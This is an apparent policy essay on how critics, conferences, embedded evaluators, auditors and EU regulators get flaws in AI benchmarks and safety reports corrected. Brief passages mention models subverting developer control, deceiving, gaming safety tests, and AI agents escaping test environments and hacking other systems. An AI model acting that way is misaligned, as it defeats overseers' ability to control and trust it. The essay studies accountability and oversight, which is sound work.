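People who bet against a company sometimes pay for science nobody else wants to fund. In 2021 a lawyer acting for two scientists who had bet against Cassava Sciences, a company developing an Alzheimer's drug, hired the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag to examine the research behind the drug. Schrag found images that looked manipulated, according to Charles Piller's *Blots on a field?*, published in *Science* in 2022. The lawyer asked the American drug regulator to halt the company's trials, but the regulator refused.

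In 2024 Cassava, without admitting wrongdoing, paid $40 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about an earlier trial of its drug. The drug failed in a large trial that November. Investors had good reason to look more closely, though neither event proves that anyone manipulated an image.

The clients' bet also gave Cassava an easy reply, because they stood to gain whether or not the accusation was fair. The company sued several of its critics for defamation. A critic with money at stake may face the same kind of legal bills that deter other people.

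More encouragingly, the paid investigation also led Schrag to suspicious images in a famous 2006 *Nature* paper on Alzheimer's, which he noticed while looking into related research. No listed company depended on that paper, so no short seller had a reason to pay anyone to investigate it. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

Authorities seldom disproved the short sellers' accusations in Ljungqvist and Qian's study, but those short sellers needed investors to believe them and so had a reputation to protect. A rival that attacks a benchmark has a similar motive but may not suffer the same damage to its reputation if it is wrong. Datacurve's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be sound, and readers could have trusted it sooner if somebody without a competing product had repeated the work. Repeating it now takes little effort, at least for tests with public code.

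### Grants that last longer than a year

A multi-year grant that doesn't depend on early results is the nearest equivalent, for a critic, to a hedge fund's ban on withdrawals. It reduces the risk that the critic will lose funding before a slow argument has succeeded, though it doesn't make any experiment cheaper.

The best-known evidence for such grants comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter government grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, reviews them after five years and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published almost twice as many papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but they also had more flops. The institute's funding is also more generous, so the length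 of the grants may not explain the whole difference. Success in biology is also different from getting a flaw fixed.

Funders are more likely to keep good critics if they wait longer before judging them. Suppose a good critic has a 60% chance of producing a useful result in any year. A funder who drops anyone after a single bad year has only an 8% chance of keeping that critic for five years. A funder who waits five years and asks for at least two useful results has a 91% chance of renewing the critic's grant.

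The same funder will also renew the poor critic's grant 26% of the time, and will already have paid for five years of poor work. Investors dislike being locked in for the same reason. A funder could limit the loss by starting with a small grant or by asking specialists to judge the quality of a critic's evidence before anyone knows whether the developer will act on it. The second method suits AI better than finance, because readers can check a critic's argument, while hedge funds keep their strategies secret.

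A fixed-term grant that the funder can't withdraw also helps critics of AI companies. Even if the funder wants to stay on good terms with a developer, the critic is free to publish at least until the grant runs out.

### When weak criticism becomes cheap too

Making good complaints easier to produce also makes bad ones easier to produce. Software projects have already had this problem. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described a real vulnerability. Many of the others were plausible nonsense from language models. He ended curl's bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because the prospect of money was attracting more reports than his small team could read.

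The ICML project produced 6,816 logbooks in less than three weeks. By comparison, the NeurIPS reproduction track accepted 16 papers in 2026 (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2026).

Better models should reduce the share of false alarms but won't eliminate them, because that share rises as real errors become rarer. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 5% of them faulty. A checker that catches 60% of the faulty questions and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones will report 15 real errors and about 14 false ones. If the owner then reduces the faulty questions to 1%, the same checker will report three real errors and about 15 false ones. About five out of six reports will then be wrong, which gives the owner good reason to stop reading them.

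A critic with a real finding is then like Yudkowsky's expert, who can't be heard over equally urgent appeals from people who are mistaken. The work of correction has moved from the critic, who used to spend weeks on a proof, to the owner, who now has to sort through the reports.

One defence is to accept only complaints that come with a working demonstration, like the short programs that Iversen and colleagues' agent writes. The owner can run the demonstration in a minute and reject the complaint if it fails. This rule would work well for complaints about faulty answer keys, leaked solutions and broken grading software. But it would exclude many of the most important complaints about safety testing, because no program can demonstrate that a company's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence.

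## Getting a proven flaw fixed

A critic who has proved a flaw usually needs somebody else to act. Conference organisers decide whether to publish the proof, a benchmark's owner decides whether to release a new version, and a developer decides whether to rewrite its safety report. Recent attempts to influence these decisions include new places to publish criticism and European fines.

### A track for refutations

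Journals can correct or retract an article, but the large machine-learning conferences, where most AI researchers prefer to publish, can do little once they have accepted a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that these conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper, no way to attach a correction and no power to make authors withdraw it. They propose that NeurIPS and similar conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed criticism of influential earlier work.

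Critics currently have only poor ways to report flaws in published work. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because they thought colleagues wouldn't value a paper about it. The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a way of representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from across the internet.

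Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing would prevent such cases. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Its unpaid reviewers have a few weeks, and proving a deep flaw often takes much longer.

In the proposed track, reviewers would judge how rigorous and constructive a critique is and how much the criticised work matters. The original authors could reply during review, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. A separate track would help because ordinary reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticised, and a few have ties to its authors.

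The track would also cover papers whose experiments can be repeated but don't support their conclusions. Several well-known papers predicted that AI models would quickly degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. Their experiments discarded all the original data at each step. When other researchers kept the original data and added the new output to it, the models degraded little or not at all. Many complaints about safety reports likewise concern what a company concluded from its results.

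The main conference tracks already accept some important critiques, but that doesn't help a critic whose finding is useful but narrow. However, a dedicated track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics who declared a defence against attacks on image classifiers ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Letting the original authors reply should catch some of these errors, though it also slows publication.

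The case for the track is largely anecdotal, as its proposers acknowledge. Some of them also write critiques of this kind and would benefit from a prestigious place to publish them.

### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS made two changes that partly meet the proposal. It gave an official track to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small experiment in 2018. It also renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and declared that papers mainly criticising or stress-testing an evaluation were "fully in scope".

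The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge wanted to reward work that goes unrewarded when papers are judged by novelty, the field's usual standard. But under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, and the paper does not appear in the conference's proceedings. The table compares both tracks with the proposal.

| Proposed feature | Reproducibility track | Evaluations and Datasets track |
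|---|---|---|
| An official place at a leading conference | Presentation only | Presentation and publication in the proceedings |
| Criticism of conclusions as well as results | Only if reproducibility is the main subject | Yes, for tests and datasets |
| Criticism of any influential paper | Only papers from 2025 onwards | No date limit, but only work on evaluation or data |
| A formal reply from the original authors | None announced | None announced |
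| A link from the original paper to the critique | None announced | None announced |

The date limit excludes Doc2Vec and the original SWE-bench paper of 2023. The Evaluations and Datasets track is the better option for someone who has found a flaw in a benchmark, because NeurIPS explicitly invites audits, negative results and studies of how existing benchmarks fail. The track also hides authors' names from reviewers by default, which protects junior critics. But anonymity is awkward when the evidence includes public exchanges with the benchmark's owner.

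These changes increase the reward for proving a flaw, but they don't reduce the work of proving it, and neither track requires the owner to fix anything. The Evaluations and Datasets track is also slow for a field that changes so quickly. Its 2026 submissions were due on 6 May, and decisions came on 24 September. If the 2027 dates are similar, a critic who finished on 7 May 2026 would wait more than 16 months for a decision. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. The reproducibility track avoids much of the wait for a decision because TMLR accepts papers all year.

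### Withdrawing a bad test

A published critique doesn't take a benchmark out of use. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a guide to good practice for benchmark makers, treats retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life. Few owners seem to plan for it. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five makers of safety benchmarks, and four had no plans even to update theirs.

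One alternative to retirement is Gabor's idea of frequent small fixes, which owners could publish as numbered versions. Owners would need to rerun old models only for new or reworded questions. Suppose a model answered 380 of 500 questions correctly, or 76%, and the owner then deletes 60 faulty questions, including 15 on which the model was marked correct. The owner can calculate the new score, 365 out of 440 or 83%, from the stored answers. For reworded questions, an owner could run both versions on the models that are still available and publish the two scores side by side for a few months.

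A test's owner could also announce in advance when they would retire it, such as when experts dispute more than a certain share of its answers. Committing early makes it harder to keep or drop a test because of how well a favoured model scores on it.

AI 800-2, a draft document from early 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives guidance on choosing an automated benchmark for a language model, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Guidance like this could help with missing margins of error and exaggerated claims, because a customer or official could ask a developer whether it had followed the recommended practice. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST can't order anyone to withdraw a test.

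Nobody has general authority to withdraw a flawed benchmark from use. Its owner can stop supporting it, but other people keep their copies. A ranking site can drop it, as Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro. Governments can decide which tests count for their own purposes, and the European Commission can update the benchmarks it uses to help decide which models fall under its strictest rules. A developer can still advertise a score on a test that the owner, ranking sites and governments have all abandoned, unless the advertisement breaks a law against misleading customers or investors.

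Version numbers and retirement rules mainly make it easier for owners to correct flaws. They don't provide the resources for upkeep, which many owners avoid, and a careless owner could release a new version every year without fixing the flaws critics reported.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers' own tests and reports are harder for outsiders to influence, because the company controls both the evidence and the text of the reports. Embedded evaluators have more access to both, but how much they can achieve depends on the terms they work under, which changed quickly at Anthropic during 2026.

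METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for the evaluation it published in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under a different agreement. They reviewed only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

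On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement, under which six METR employees would get office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

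OpenAI divided its first embedded assessments among four organisations. The table draws on the terms Transluce published, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions |
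| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Some findings as the work progresses, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later the company's monitoring | Its conclusions, with possible redactions |
| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only |

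OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. The rules for publishing what staff say in conversation are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

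Transluce will likewise publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This slightly discourages OpenAI from refusing, since readers may ask what it was hiding. Transluce also says it does not have the "employee-level" access that Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI agreed to voluntarily, but considered that promise unmet.

#### Who pays and who depends on whom

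Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, and neither does METR for its work at Anthropic, though the companies supply the computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. At the salaries METR advertised for its forensics job, their time would have cost about $210,000 to $310,000. Embedding staff at a company therefore solves the problem of access, but METR's donors still have to pay a large bill.

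Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that if their independence rules applied to METR, many of its employees might be unable to assess Anthropic. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may still help OpenAI find problems, but it is a weaker check on what the company tells the public.

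Developers also have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing valuable secrets with outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Embedding mostly makes it easier to prove flaws that outsiders can't see. It changes a developer's incentives only as far as the developer fears an unfavourable report, and the developer can decline to renew the arrangement.

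### What METR found at Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

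Anthropic's wording matched its central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR later estimated about two and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless.

The distinction mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

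#### The evidence readers can't see

METR saw figures on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing it uses and how it expects future models to perform. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, along with METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

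This was a change from METR's spring study of four developers. In that study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November study examined in more detail how one company builds its models, which is what its competitors most want to know. Deeper access can therefore lead to a conclusion that is better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

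Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November seeking the withheld material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

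#### What Anthropic changed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic accepted that the threshold applied but did not accept that its July models had crossed it. The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

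METR's earlier review of the February report led to a more direct correction. Among other problems, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR published both its original review and an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Publishing both lets readers see the original problems, which a company might otherwise correct silently.

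In both cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk but criticised the evidence or wording. Anthropic could therefore accept much of the criticism without stopping a release. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep using would be harder to accept.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, extends outside scrutiny to more developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

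The order of these deadlines is a problem because the auditors are due to start a month before there are common standards to audit against. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm to check whether it followed its own rules. The auditor might then confirm that the company ran every test it had promised, but not assess whether the tests were any good.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established rules, but AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could verify or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's tests only because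 training taught it to pass them.

Cotra's argument applies less to simpler flaws. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to check whether evaluators reported margins of error, counted missing survey answers correctly or gave the model enough attempts.

How auditors are paid also matters. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of hiring environmental auditors. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The centrally paid auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

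That is strong evidence about auditors' incentives. But while an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, nobody can directly measure whether a safety argument is sound. Rechecking would work best for benchmark scores and other results that a second team can reproduce. The Accord's companies are due to hire their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The Accord is voluntary. The table separates promises like this from duties that somebody can enforce.

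| Measure | Status | Main consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks | Voluntary | None directly |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary | Political pressure and bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators' access and right to publish | Private agreement | A dispute with the evaluator, and bad publicity |
| Accurate statements in a US securities filing | Legal duty | Penalties and lawsuits from investors |
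| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | Legal duty | Fines and restrictions on sales |

A company can make a promise more binding by repeating it to investors. Anthropic's statement about its threshold carries more legal risk in a securities filing than it would in a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading filings. But they would have to show that the error mattered to them financially, and few flaws in a single safety test would matter in that way.

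### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A published proof that a common test is unsound could therefore become evidence that a provider still relying on that test has broken the law. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it. Unlike METR or Transluce, those experts would not need the developer's invitation.

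The risk of a fine gives developers a financial reason to correct a flaw, but the strength of that reason depends on enforcement. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €60 million, about the same as a week's delay in the earlier invented example of a profitable model. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the expected cost is €6 million, far less than the cost of waiting a week for a better test.

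The law helps critics less. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. An academic who has found a flaw would have to persuade the panel, one of these companies or the Commission itself. Providers might also respond to the law by documenting their tests more thoroughly without improving them, especially while experts disagree about what counts as the state of the art.

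The first cases seem likely to follow incidents rather than published criticism. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both by mid-October how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could penalise poor testing of a model on sale but would have much less power over the training and internal testing that embedded evaluators have only begun to examine.
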